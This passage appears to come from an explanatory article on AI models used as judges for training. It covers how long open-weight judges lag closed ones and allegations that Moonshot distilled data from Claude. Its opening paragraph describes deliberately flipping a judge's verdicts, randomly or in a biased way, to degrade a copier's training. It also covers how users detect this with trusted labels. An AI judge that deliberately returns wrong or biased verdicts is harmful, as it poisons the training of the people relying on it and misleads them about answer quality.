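If $J = 0.8$, flipping one verdict in ten at random would lower $J$ to 0.64. Random flips would mostly slow training, while flips that favored some feature of the answers could do much more harm. The user could detect either kind by regularly testing the judge on answers with trusted labels. The agencies say the Chinese companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

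### How long a better judge stays out of reach

A judge with downloadable weights avoids these problems, since no provider can retire it, alter its verdicts or close the user's account. Such models now trail closed ones by only a short time, which weakens the usual objection that they are less capable. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

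These figures come from general benchmarks, which don't measure grading directly. The lag in grading may be shorter or longer than they suggest, depending on the task. It may be close to zero for some tasks, as when an open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Japanese medical rubrics. Raschka's comparison also covers only models that the public can use, and a company may keep a stronger judge for internal use.

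The lag is also a better guide to how long a withheld judge's advantage will last when that advantage comes from a more capable model. A copier may then only have to wait a few months for an open model that is about as good. Waiting helps less if the advantage comes from months spent collecting expert labels, because a newer model may still misread a criterion that the experts interpret in an unusual way, and the copier would need labels from similar experts to notice.

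Open models' short lag may depend on access to closed models. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A later model in the Kimi series now leads Raschka's comparison. China's Commerce Ministry denies that Chinese companies distill American models. If the agencies are right and providers get better at blocking distillation, open models could fall further behind, and it would take longer than three months for one to match a withheld judge.
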